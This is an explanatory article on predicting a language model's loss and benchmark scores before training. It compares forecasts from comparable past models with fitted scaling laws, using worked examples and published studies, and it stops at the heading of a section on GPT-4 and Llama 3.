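# Predicting a model's capabilities before training: comparable past models versus fitted trends

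## What can be known about a model before it is trained

Predicting a language model's capabilities before training means using the plan for a training run and the results of earlier runs to estimate what the finished model will be able to do. Developers usually want this estimate to decide whether a run is worth the money, since training a large model tends to cost tens of millions of dollars and can take months, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Some developers also need forecasts because they have promised safeguards that depend on what a future model can do.

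### Parameters, tokens, loss and scores

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Almost all language models today are neural networks that use the Transformer design. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a model is "large" because of its number of parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts step by step to make the predictions fit the training text better. The network reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its architecture is its layout, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are, and whether it uses all its parameters for every token (a dense model) or only a selected part of them (a mixture-of-experts model).

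Loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given all earlier tokens), summed over T tokens.

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the sum. A token predicted correctly with complete certainty adds nothing, so a lower sum is better. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

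Training comes in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a dense model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pre-trained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, a stage it calls midtraining, and on 100 billion tokens that included long documents. Post-training came last and consisted of fine-tuning on worked examples, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. The team took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished model, including about nine days of post-training.

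The stages after pre-training can change a score substantially, and midtraining sometimes changes it more than post-training does. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores after each stage on a benchmark of how-to instructions. Olmo 3 32B scored 31.0 after pre-training, 38.3 after midtraining and 43.2 after post-training. Its predecessor, OLMo 2 32B, scored 17.7, 35.5 and 40.6 at the same stages. The gap between the two models shrank from 13 points after pre-training to under three after midtraining, and post-training barely changed it.

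### What the developer has in hand

Before training starts, a developer knows the architecture, the number of parameters and tokens, and the data mixture, because it chose them. It also has results from pilot runs. To choose the data for Olmo 3, the team ran experiments, the largest of which trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The team worked out its recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

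Before training, a developer does not know the model's final loss or any of its evaluation scores. It knows even less about post-training, which is not yet fully planned. Theory gives little guidance on the settings for reinforcement learning, so Ettinger and colleagues had to find them by experimenting on the base model they had just trained.

The developer can work out the training compute in advance. Take a plan for a dense model with N = 30 billion parameters and D = 6 trillion training tokens. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4N. That gives 6N operations per token, a derivation that *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on automatic lip-reading, sets out for its own models. So:

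C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula's figure is a little low. A detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives 1.12 to 1.20 times that figure for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, which would put this plan nearer 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^24. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of parameters active on each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) shows that the formula then stays close to a full count. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model must first generate its attempts and a reference copy must then process them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass for each of these steps to the ordinary training compute.

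By the same formula, pre-training Olmo 3 32B took about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, so the plan is realistic, though well below frontier scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 400 times as much.

### Three things to forecast

A forecast can be about a model's loss, a benchmark score, or a dangerous capability, and success in predicting one does not carry over to the others.

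Loss is the easiest property of a model to predict before training. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series, a run of 10^23 FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run, according to the model card of Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

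Scores are harder to predict than loss, because the forecaster also has to know how loss turns into correct answers. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained small models with about 1% of the compute of two larger ones, then predicted the larger models' accuracy on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The average error was about four percentage points. It was under two points on four of the sets, but on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was off by about 17% of the true score. Small pilots can also be useless for predicting scores, because Marin's models score near chance on the benchmarks below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the probability they give to correct answers improves smoothly. A pilot of one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens uses 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below that level.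 Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, stay at chance in small models and appear only in larger ones.

Dangerous capabilities include giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon and breaking into a defended computer network. Evaluators use benchmark questions as a stand-in, but what an attacker can get out of a model also depends on its post-training and the tools around it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites post-training and data selection as reasons why pre-training compute predicts a deployed model's capabilities less well than a base model's. None of the error figures in this section are for dangerous capabilities.

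### Two ways to make the forecast

One way to forecast a planned model's results is to use the measured results of comparables, past models that are close enough to the plan in compute, data and architecture. A nearest-neighbour forecast automates this by averaging the results of the k most similar past models. For the plan above, Olmo 3 32B is an obvious candidate because its size and compute are almost the same. This method assumes that similar inputs give similar outcomes, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B have the same number of parameters and much the same architecture. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the post-trained OLMo 2 scored 0.9 out of 100. Olmo 3.1 Think, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 78.1, so a forecast based on the older model would have been about 77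 points too low.

The other way is to fit a trend. The forecaster takes a formula with a few constants, estimates the constants from past models, and calculates the value for the new run. A formula that relates loss or score to parameters, data or compute is a scaling law. Its data points usually come from one model family, whose members share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size and amount of data. This method assumes that outcomes change smoothly along a known curve, and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the last data point. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than a thousand scaling laws to published models and checked each against the largest models of its family. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4% of the loss. Training the same model again from a different random start can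 shift the loss by up to 3.5%, so the error could not be much lower.

### How to score a forecast

The commonest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |forecast − outcome|, over n forecasts.

Suppose a developer forecasts scores of 40, 60 and 75, and the model gets 46, 58 and 74. The errors are 6, 2 and 1 points, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 3 points. The MAE doesn't reflect the direction of an error, so it is the same whether a model scores six points above the forecast or six points below, even though underestimating the model is more worrying when the capability might be dangerous.

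An MAE also means little without a comparison. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of runs already under way. It divides each forecast's error by the error of a baseline that repeats the last observed value, then converts the ratio into a skill score, on which 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means a perfect forecast.

A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a number. About nine in ten outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 90% intervals. If fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident. Anyone can capture every outcome by making the intervals wide enough, so full coverage doesn't prove that the forecasts are good.

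### Inside and outside the range of past models

A forecast is an interpolation if the new run lies within the range of the past models, and an extrapolation if it lies outside that range, for example because it uses more compute than any of them. A nearest-neighbour forecast averages the results of comparable past models, so it can never be higher than the best of those results, even when the new run uses more compute than all of them. Choshen and colleagues tried a similar method, which assumed that each target model would do no better than the best smaller model in its family, and were wrong by 18% on average.

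A fitted trend can be extended beyond its data, but its predictions there may be wrong. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) compared several predictors of final loss on records of finished training runs. On one collection, a flexible, general-purpose predictor for tabular data had a mean absolute error of 0.0080 for models of sizes it had seen and 0.0178 for larger ones. The error of a plain scaling-law formula fell from 0.0285 to 0.0205. The flexible predictor was still slightly more accurate on the larger models, although its error had more than doubled.

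Frontier runs are nearly always extrapolations because their compute grows so fast. The training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a run that keeps to that pace uses about five times as much compute as the largest of the year before. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts useful, on the benchmark it tested, when the fitted models came within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, which is a little under three years of growth at that pace. The small pilots are much further off, since the 30-billion-parameter plan needs 1,800 times the compute of a pilot with one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

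Whether predicting a run is interpolation or extrapolation depends on which models it is compared with. A planned run may use an amount of compute well within the range the industry has already used, but far beyond the range of a developer that has trained only small pilots. A new data mixture or post-training method also takes a run outside the range of past models, whatever its size.

### Before the run, or after it has started

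A forecast made before training can use only the plan and past runs. The first loss readings, available once training begins, make forecasts much more accurate. In August 2026, Li and Liu froze a forecast for Marin's "Hero Run", a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion total parameters and 23 billion active, using four smaller runs and readings from the first 3.84% of the run itself. Over the next 14 readings, the forecast's mean absolute error was 0.0216. With the smaller runs alone, the same method would have had an error of 0.0788, worse than the 0.0576 of Marin's own scaling law, which also used only the smaller runs.

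The 90% interval contained all 14 outcomes, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If the readings were independent, an interval with exactly 90% coverage would contain all 14 about 23% of the time, and readings from a single run are not independent. The last reading came at 14.61% of training, so the final loss remains untested.

Other researchers wait until training has begun. Zhao and colleagues let their forecasters see the first 20% of a run, and Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss generally becomes predictable about a third of the way through. Most published tests are backtests, in which researchers "predict" models that already exist, as Bhagia and colleagues did. Backtests are inexpensive and useful, but they let researchers adjust the method after seeing the answer, which is impossible when forecasting before a run.

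### Why safety raises the stakes

A forecast made a third of the way through a training run is often good enough for saving compute, but it may be late for safety, because a partly trained model already exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that training is much less reversible than release, because a developer can withdraw a product but thieves can still take the weights. METR also urges developers to forecast what future models will be able to do and not to build any that their safeguards cannot handle. Companies also use their best models internally for weeks or months before release; Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced. Safeguards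 take time to build. The research institute RAND concluded that protecting the weights of much more capable models would require investment well beyond the current path, starting at once, and SecurityWeek reported from RAND's study that the necessary measures could take five years. Epoch AI projects that frontier training runs will reach about nine months in length by around 2027.

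## Forecasting from comparable past models

The simplest way to forecast a model's capabilities before training is to look up how similar models performed. An expert can do this by eye, but writing out the procedure shows how many choices the forecast depends on, some of which can change it by many points.

### The procedure

The forecaster first chooses which features to compare models on, using only those the developer knows before training. The obvious ones are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Training compute alone is not enough, because a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens takes as much compute as one with 300 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, but the two may score very differently. Other candidates include the share of code in the training text, details of the architecture and the planned post-training.

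These features have different units, so the forecaster puts them on a common scale. The first step is to take logarithms of compute, parameters and tokens, because ratios matter more than differences. For example, a planned run might use 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, and two past models might have used 6 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24. On a logarithmic scale the two models are about equally close to the plan, because the plan has 1.8 times the compute of the smaller model and the larger model has 1.85 times the compute of the plan. In raw FLOP, the smaller model would be almost twice as close. The forecaster then divides each feature by its standard deviation among the past models. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a model is a mixture of experts, can count as 1 or 0.

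The distance between the plan and past model i combines the differences on all the features:

d(i) = √( Σ w(j) × [(x(j) − x(i, j)) / s(j)]² ), summed over the features j.

Here x(j) is the plan's value on feature j, x(i, j) is the past model's value, s(j) is the standard deviation and w(j) is the weight the forecaster gives the feature. The result depends heavily on the weights. If post-training has a weight of zero, OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B count as almost equally good comparables, despite the 77-point gap between their AIME scores. A program can also learn from training records which differences matter, as in Li and Liu's work.

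Next the forecaster picks the k past models with the smallest distances. Increasing k reduces the effect of any one unusual model but brings in less similar ones. The forecaster can choose k by hiding each past model in turn, predicting its score from the others, and keeping the k that gives the smallest mean absolute error. Hiding a whole model family at once is safer, because predicting a model's score from others in its family makes the test too easy.

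Closer neighbours usually get more weight. In inverse-distance weighting, a neighbour at half the distance counts twice as much:

forecast = Σ [score(i) / d(i)] / Σ [1 / d(i)], summed over the k neighbours.

The forecaster may then adjust for known differences between the models. If developers tested a past model with more worked examples in the prompt than the new model will get, the past model's score may be too high, and rerunning the test is better than guessing a correction. Adjusting for extra compute is harder, because the forecaster has to know how many points the extra compute adds.

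The last step is to use the range of the neighbours' scores as the forecast interval. If the new model does not differ systematically from its k neighbours, its score is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/(k + 1). With three neighbours, the range is therefore only a 50% interval. For the range to be a 90% interval, the forecaster needs 19 neighbours.

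Planners of large construction projects use a similar method called reference-class forecasting, which grew out of research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how the planner picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and compares the new project with that distribution. This is called an "outside view" because the planner doesn't try to foresee the particular events that might delay the new project. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum, close to the 19 neighbours in the calculation above.

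### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three past models share an architecture and a data mixture and differ only in compute. The planned run will again use 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, which has a base-10 logarithm of 24.03.

| Past model | Compute (FLOP) | log10 of compute | Score | Distance from plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10^23 | 23.78 | 52 | 0.26 | 26% |
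| B | 8 × 10^23 | 23.90 | 57 | 0.13 | 50% |
| C | 2 × 10^24 | 24.30 | 66 | 0.27 | 24% |

The nearest-neighbour forecast is 0.26 × 52 + 0.50 × 57 + 0.24 × 66, or about 58. The neighbours range from 52 to 66.

A fitted trend uses the same three points differently. The straight line that fits them best, by least squares, is:

score ≈ 58.3 + 25.8 × (log10 C − 23.99).

The line rises about 26 points for each tenfold increase in compute and predicts about 59 for the planned run. The two methods' forecasts differ by about a point, so it hardly matters which one the developer uses.

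### Runs larger than any neighbour

If the developer instead plans a run of 10^25 FLOP, five times the compute of model C, the distances become 1.22, 1.10 and 0.70, and the weights become 26%, 29% and 45%. The nearest-neighbour forecast is then about 60, six points below model C's score, while the line gives about 84.

No choice of weights can fix this, because the weights are never negative and they add up to one:

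Σ weight(i) × score(i) ≤ Σ weight(i) × best score = best score.

Making the run larger lowers the forecast, because the three distances become more alike in proportion and the weights even out. At 10^26 FLOP the forecast is 59, and it continues to fall towards the plain average of 58.3. The interval stays at the neighbours' range of 52 to 66 however large the run is, so the forecaster gets no warning from it either.

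Predicting each past model from the other two would have revealed the problem. The forecast is about 7 points too high for A, 2 points too low for B and 11 points too low for C. The error is largest for C, which used more compute than A or B.

A forecaster can adjust each neighbour's score for the extra compute before averaging. With the line's slope of 25.8 points per tenfold increase, the three scores become about 83, 85 and 84, and their weighted average is 84, which matches the line's forecast. But the slope came from a fitted trend, so nearly the whole difference between 60 and 84 now depends on that trend. Adjusting by judgement also relies on a trend. A forecaster who adds "about ten points" to model C's score for five times the compute has assumed a slope of about 14 points per tenfold increase, without writing it down or testing it.

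The line can also fail, because it predicts scores above 100%, which are impossible, beyond about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Actual scores must level off before that, but three points between 52% and 66% give no information about where.

Reference-class forecasting is also less reliable for projects that go beyond past examples. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), the method starts by assuming that a project will do no better or worse than similar past ones, with any adjustment made afterwards. This is a reasonable starting point for roads. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, but treats them as very rare. Such cases are not rare in frontier AI, because the largest runs are nearly always extrapolations.

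### Which features make models similar

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tested how much forecasts improve when models are compared on more than size and token count. They collected 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, all dense Transformers without later fine-tuning, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each model they recorded architecture details, such as the number of attention heads and the type of normalisation between layers, and the make-up of the training data, such as the percentages of web text, code and books. Few developers publish their training text, so the team also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and used these as clues to its training data.

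The team then used decision trees to build a predictor for each benchmark. A decision tree sorts past models into groups by their features and gives each group a value, so models in the same group work much like neighbours. Each predictor started with parameters and tokens as its features. A selection procedure then added whichever feature reduced the error most, and stopped when no feature helped. The team backtested each predictor by training it on two thirds of the models and predicting the remaining third, in rotation. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points on five of the benchmarks.

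| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens | With selected extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (final word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions, five worked examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Parameter and token counts account for most of the reduction in error. On MMLU, they cut the error of the median guess by 8.3 points, and the extra features cut it by only another 0.4. The extra features helped most on Lambada, where they removed 28% of the remaining error, and least on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, where they removed about 3%.

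The share of code in the training data was the most widely useful extra feature, and the procedure selected it for seven of the 13 tests. A larger share was associated with better scores on HumanEval, but above roughly 20 to 25% it was associated with worse scores on tests of ordinary language. Most architectural details unrelated to size had small effects. A forecaster with little time should therefore match past models on size first, then training tokens, then the data mixture.

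Some of the selected features are unavailable before training because they come from passages that the finished model wrote. The predictors for six of the 13 tests use at least one of these features. The largest improvement, on Lambada, doesn't depend on them. For that test, the procedure added only the share of code in the training data and whether parts of each layer run in parallel, both of which a developer knows when planning the model.

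The reported errors may still understate the error on a new model. The collection contains near-duplicates, such as Pythia 12B and a version of it trained on the same text with duplicates removed, so the predictor may have learned from a near-duplicate of the model it was tested on. Liu and colleagues also state that their predictor is suited to interpolation, since decision trees cannot continue a trend past the largest model in their training data. They left out mixture-of-experts models and everything after pre-training, so the results don't help with comparing post-training recipes.

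In its one check on new runs, the team trained models of 460 million parameters on different data mixtures, and the patterns from the 92 models largely held. This tested whether a change in the data moves performance in the expected direction, but it did not test a forecast of the score.

### Predicting scores from other models' scores

A forecaster can identify similar models from their scores instead of choosing features by hand. Online shops recommend products in this way, by finding customers with similar tastes. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected the published scores of 72 models on 29 tasks. The table was only 56% full because no one had tested every model on every task.

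In the simplest version of the method, called matrix factorisation, a program assigns a short list of numbers to each model and another to each task. To predict a score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the known scores, then uses them to predict the missing scores. When the team hid 5% of the known scores at random, the predictions were off by 9.5 points on average. A neural network that also used facts about the models and tasks, including parameter counts, token counts and the ability each task tests, was off by 7.9 points.

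Those tests are easier than a forecast before training, because the program usually had the same model's scores on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also took 12 of the larger models in the table, hid all of each model's scores, and predicted them. The average error ranged from 8.0 points for Qwen-14B to 30.8 for Gopher-280B, with a mean of about 16 across the 12 models. For Llama 3 70B, the error was 19.3 points with no scores and 10.7 with two, which a developer can't have before training.

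On models with no known scores, a scaling law fitted to smaller members of the same family had lower squared error than the collaborative method. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the method as better than scaling laws at predicting larger models. The scaling law's forecasts clustered around 50%, so they did not separate easy tasks from hard ones well. The collaborative method had the lower error only when two scores were known. This comparison therefore slightly favours the fitted trend for forecasts made before training.

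A forecast that averages the scores of past models can't be much more accurate than those scores, which are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that studies often report different scores for the same model on the same task, typically within ten points of each other, because they use different prompts, model versions and numbers of questions.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies the same idea to a newer table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its predictor is unreliable for a model with no close neighbour in the table. It also needs a few of the new model's scores, so it can only reduce testing after training. The paper suggests that data about a model's size, architecture and training text could help place it among the others before anyone has tested it.

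When a model is made from other models, its ancestry can help predict its capabilities. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 2,934 public models, many of which developers had made by fine-tuning an existing model or merging several. Their simplest method predicts a model's answers by averaging the results of its close relatives. Across a varied set of models, its predictions had a correlation of 0.523 with actual performance. A neural network reached 0.256, but it had only three design factors for each model: its architecture, its size and whether it was fine-tuned, merged or neither.

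Averaging relatives did worse within a single family. Among models derived from Qwen 2.5 7B, its correlation was 0.367, compared with 0.460 for the design-factor network. The correlation also depended on the ability tested, at 0.612 on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, but 0.175 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely. Tamura and colleagues infer that fine-tuning changes instruction-following a great deal and leaves harder reasoning closer to the parent's level. They measured correlation because they wanted to rank models, and a method can do that well even if every forecast is ten points too low. They also found the approach less effective for new architectures without clear ancestry, so it is more useful for planning a fine-tune than a model trained from scratch.

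### The case for comparables

The strongest argument for using comparable models is that they require no assumption about the shape of the curve between scale and score, which helps when that shape is unusual. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues found that scores seem to fall and then rise as models grow. A power law in parameters and tokens explained 29% of the variation between models on that benchmark, compared with 85% on GSM8K. Extending a rising or falling curve through such data can get even the direction of change wrong, while models of similar scale on the same part of the curve would still give a sensible forecast.

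A comparable model's scores also reflect details that no formula includes. A developer who reuses the recipe of Olmo 3 32B for a model of similar size also reuses its filters, tokeniser and many small settings, and Olmo 3's scores already reflect their combined effect. This may be why model family was one of the more influential factors in Zhang and colleagues' predictor. They suggest that it stands in for differences in data quality and architecture that the other factors miss. The advantage of using a comparable model shrinks as the developer changes the recipe, and a new post-training method can remove most of it.

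A forecast from comparables is also easy for other people to check. A critic can ask why the developer chose these models, propose a closer one, and rerun the tests if the weights are public. This matters for safety because a developer who wants a low forecast can leave out the strongest comparable. In the invented example, dropping model C lowers the forecast for the 1.08 × 10^24 run from 58 to 55. A critic who knows that model C exists can easily spot the omission, whereas finding a questionable choice in a curve fit may take a statistician. The EU's Code of Practice allows a comparison of this kind, between a developer's new model and an already assessed "safe reference model".

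### Missing public data

Outsiders can check a comparison only if they know how the past models were made, and for the most capable models they often do not. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public evidence on 62 AI systems as of August 12, 2026. Training compute was available for all 35 systems with open weights but missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose which systems to include, so these shares apply to the sample, not the whole industry.

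A comparable needs a known result as well as known inputs. Costa found METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that a model completes half the time, for 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven of these also had a compute estimate. Even if all seven were good comparables for a new model, the range of their time horizons would be only a 75% prediction interval for the new model's.

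Changes to a test can make results harder to compare. METR has revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was on average about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, so a forecaster who combines results from both versions can't correct for the change by multiplying all the old results by the same number.

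The size of the collection matters too. Zhao and colleagues asked a language model to forecast runs that were 20% complete, and gave it the records of the three most similar past runs. When those three came from a collection of 1,726 runs, its forecasting error fell by 39%. When they came from a collection of only 17, the error fell by about 10%, which may have been chance. The larger collection helped because it was more likely to contain a close match. Developers are better placed to use comparables than regulators or outside researchers because they can search their own private records, which may be much fuller than the public ones. But even a developer with records of thousands of small runs may have only a handful near the size of its next frontier model.

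## Fitting a trend to smaller models of the same family

To forecast a large model's loss, researchers train small pilot models with the recipe planned for the large one and fit a formula to their losses. Its curve levels off, unlike the straight line through the three invented models in the previous section, which eventually gave scores above 100%. To forecast a benchmark score, researchers use a second formula to convert the predicted loss into a score.

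### The formula for loss

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a team at DeepMind that trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The team used the results to design a model called Chinchilla, so researchers often call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calls E the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not give every next token a probability of one.

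A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink. If α is 0.35, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about a fifth, and halving that term takes about seven times as many parameters. A and B set the size of each term and mean little on their own.

The terms A/N^α and B/D^β are power laws, which appear as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. The total loss follows such a line only roughly, because E makes the curve flatten as the other terms shrink. Small pilots have losses well above E, so they give only indirect evidence of where the curve flattens, which is the part that matters most for a large run.

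### Estimating the constants

To estimate the five constants, the forecaster trains pilots with many combinations of parameter count N and token count D. The two have to vary separately. If every pilot has 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and the forecaster can't tell how much each contributed to the loss. A forecaster who will keep the same ratio in the final run can avoid this problem by fitting a simpler formula in compute alone. All the pilots need the same tokeniser and held-out text, or their losses are not comparable.

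A program then searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated Hoffmann and colleagues' search to check the original constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the position and colour of the dots on a published graph, and left out five outliers. Their program compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It squared small errors but counted large ones only in proportion to their size, so that one failed run could not pull the curve towards it. A search like this can settle on a poor answer, so the team started it from 4,500 combinations of constants.

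The team measured the uncertainty by refitting the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from the original 240, with repeats allowed. The standard error was 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent. For B it was 1,293, more than half of the estimate, because B and β can rise or fall together with little effect on the fit.

The replication found that the published constants were wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed that their program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which caused the search to stop before it reached the best fit. Their paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run.

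The published results had contained two warning signs. The constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla with 20, the ratio supported by its two other methods. The corrected constants also give about 20. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

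*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the formula to the same recovered data and got the same E to four decimal places, with both exponents within 0.002 of the corrected values. It also found that general-purpose regression methods fitted the data better than the formula did. The better fit is useful for interpolation, but it doesn't show that those methods would predict the result of a much larger run more accurately.

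### A worked forecast

The corrected constants give this loss for the plan from the first section, with 30 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(3 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(6 × 10^12)^0.3658
≈ 1.817 + 0.109 + 0.044
≈ 1.971

A loss of 1.971 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. The table compares this forecast with the one from the original constants, before rounding, and adds a forecast for a much smaller run.

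| | Original constants (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Corrected constants (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Loss with 30 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 1.901 | 1.971 |

The two forecasts are almost identical for the small run, which lies well inside the range of the data, but they differ by 0.07, or about 3.5%, for the planned run, which uses 9,000 times as much compute. A good fit to the pilot runs is therefore weak evidence that a forecast for a much larger run is right.

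A 3.5% difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because E makes up 92% of the forecast and extra compute can reduce only the remaining 0.154. On the corrected curve, using ten times the compute, with parameters and tokens increased by the same factor, would lower the loss by 2.6%, from 1.971 to 1.920. Reaching the original forecast of 1.901 would take about 30 times the plan's compute. A 1% error in the loss is equivalent to a factor of about 2.2 in compute, and a 4% error to a factor of about 60.

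These figures apply only to Hoffmann and colleagues' training recipe. A developer using different training text and a different tokeniser would get different constants, so developers train their own small pilot models.

### From loss to score

A developer usually wants to know what a model can do, and a loss of 1.971 doesn't answer that. The usual solution has two steps. The forecaster first predicts the task loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answers on the benchmark itself. A formula like the one above often works for this, because task loss can fall smoothly even while the model's score stays at chance. The forecaster then converts task loss into a score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

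score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (task loss − m)))

The floor is the score from guessing, and the ceiling is the highest score the curve can reach. The constant m is the task loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Errors can grow when task loss is converted to a score. On an invented benchmark with a floor of 25, a ceiling of 100 and a k of 10, an error of 0.02 in task loss becomes an error of almost four points at the steepest point of the curve. If the sigmoid is also off by two points, the total error is about six points when the two errors have the same sign and about two when they have opposite signs. Near the floor, the same error of 0.02 would change the score by only a fraction of a point.

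The sigmoid's constants can cause larger errors than this. Suppose all the pilots have a task loss of about 1.2, and two curves that differ only in m both seem to fit.

| Task loss | Score if m = 0.8 | Score if m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (pilots) | 26.3 | 25.5 |
| 1.0 | 33.9 | 28.6 |
| 0.7 (planned model) | 79.8 | 62.5 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 25% by more than a point, so forecasters can't tell from the pilots which curve is right. The forecasts for the planned model are 17 points apart even though its task loss is known exactly. Forecasters can avoid this problem by adding stronger existing models when they fit the sigmoid, but they must then assume that loss converts into scores the same way for those models.

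A model's pre-training loss only partly predicts its scores on downstream tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that models with the same loss tend to get similar scores even when they differ in size and data, but that there are many exceptions. It re-examined an earlier study's results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. A task that scaled predictably in one experimental setup could show no trend in another. Some forecasters skip the loss and fit scores directly to compute, but they still have to assume a shape for the curve.

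### Early forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

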